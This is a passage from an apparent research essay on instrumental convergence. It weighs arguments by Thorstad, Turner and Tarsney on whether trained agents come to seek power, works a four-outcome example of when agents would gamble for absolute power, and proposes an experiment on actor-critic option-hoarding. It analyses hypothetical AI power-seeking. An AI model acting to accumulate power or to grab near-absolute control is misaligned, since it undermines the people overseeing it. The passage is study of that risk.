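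Krakovna and Kramar reply to Thorstad most directly, since they count only goals that training leaves open. But they assume the agent's goal is drawn at random from these, so the problem returns in every new situation. Turner answers Thorstad better with his argument about reinforced circuits, because he explains how training could push an agent's actual values toward power.

Thorstad doubts that training pushes capable systems very far in this way. Thorstad points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, and that GPT-4o rejected the strategy when it was suggested. This is reasonable evidence that language models understand the game, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training with scarce keys, because a system can describe the right action and still habitually take another. The original agents also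 made a subtler mistake than Thorstad describes, since they did open chests.

### When power gives no ranking

Tarsney shows that we often can't tell which choice gives an agent more power unless we know something about the agent's goals. The arguments so far depend on the assumption that we can tell.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Power is the range of probabilities the agent can give to those outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with its utilities drawn from an unknown distribution. That distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

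Two choices are easy to compare when the first keeps open everything the second does and adds more, because a random agent is then more likely to take the first. If the first choice extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and would even accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney argues that survival, free information and general-purpose resources can all be understood roughly this way. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

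Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of power, which is easiest to see with four outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the best expected utility on each path, along with the value of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain:

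| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 (average) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Tarsney allows distributions arbitrarily close to either case, so no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what random agents will prefer. POWER can rank any two states only because it takes a distribution of rewards as an input. With uniform utilities, the two paths happen to tie.

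The final column shows why Tarsney thinks the prediction improves when absolute power is on offer. No agent does better with anything else, and the same is nearly true of near-absolute power. But agents still differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 0 and the alternative is the power to favour one outcome. The hard-to-please agent should try for absolute power if its chance of success is above 50%, but the easy-to-please agent only if it is above 83%. If the alternative is the power to rule out one outcome, that already gives the easy-to-please agent everything it wants, so it shouldn't take any risk.

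Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world where many agents hold power and none can hope for near-absolute power. It predicts more if some future system has a good chance of gaining that much power. An agent might also be averse to power-seeking itself. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power-seeking. Thorstad could fairly reply that developers are not completely ignorant about the agents they train.

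### Whether the learned score survives

The theorems lack a mechanism by which a particular agent acquires a preference for power, and a critic could supply one. The critic's training tasks determine which kinds of power it scores highly, so it can rank the two paths that Tarsney's random agents leave unranked. A critic trained on tasks that many outcomes satisfy would favour ruling out bad outcomes, and one trained on tasks that few outcomes satisfy would favour making good outcomes likelier. The scores also measure the strength of the preference, which Thorstad's argument requires. But this mechanism works only if the policy follows the critic and the critic still gives such scores in new situations.

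In CoinRun, the actor ran through the end wall while the critic's score peaked just before it, which shows that a policy may not follow its critic's values. The actions of agents that search at decision time are more closely tied to their values. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader argued that AlphaZero does pursue reward, because a deep enough search replaces the network's estimates with actual results of the game. Turner answered that most of AlphaZero's skill lies in the network, which plays extremely well even without search. If the reader is right about deep search, it would also correct a critic that overvalued options, provided the agent's model of the environment was accurate, and the agent would then keep options open only where they helped. A shallow search would preserve the error because it relies on the critic at the end of every line.

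Continued training can correct the error too. Suppose an agent can wait in a hub, where it keeps all its options, or leave and collect a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The critic learned in earlier tasks to score the hub at 1.2. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0.99 × 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.012 for waiting and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for leaving, so training at first shifts the actor toward waiting. But both errors also lower the critic's score for the hub. As the score falls toward 1, training begins to favor leaving instead. If developers freeze the critic and keep using it to train the actor, the actor continues to shift toward waiting. If they stop all training and discard the critic, the error can persist only in habits the actor has already learned.

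An experiment could separate the critic's influence from the kind of reinforcement Turner describes. Two groups of agents would train on the same tasks, one with one-step TD errors and the other with full returns. With full returns, a critic's mistakes don't bias the updates toward any action on average. Both groups would then face situations in which spare options are useless. If only the one-step agents kept collecting options, the critic's scores would be the likely cause. If both groups did, reinforcing successful behaviour would be enough to produce the habit.
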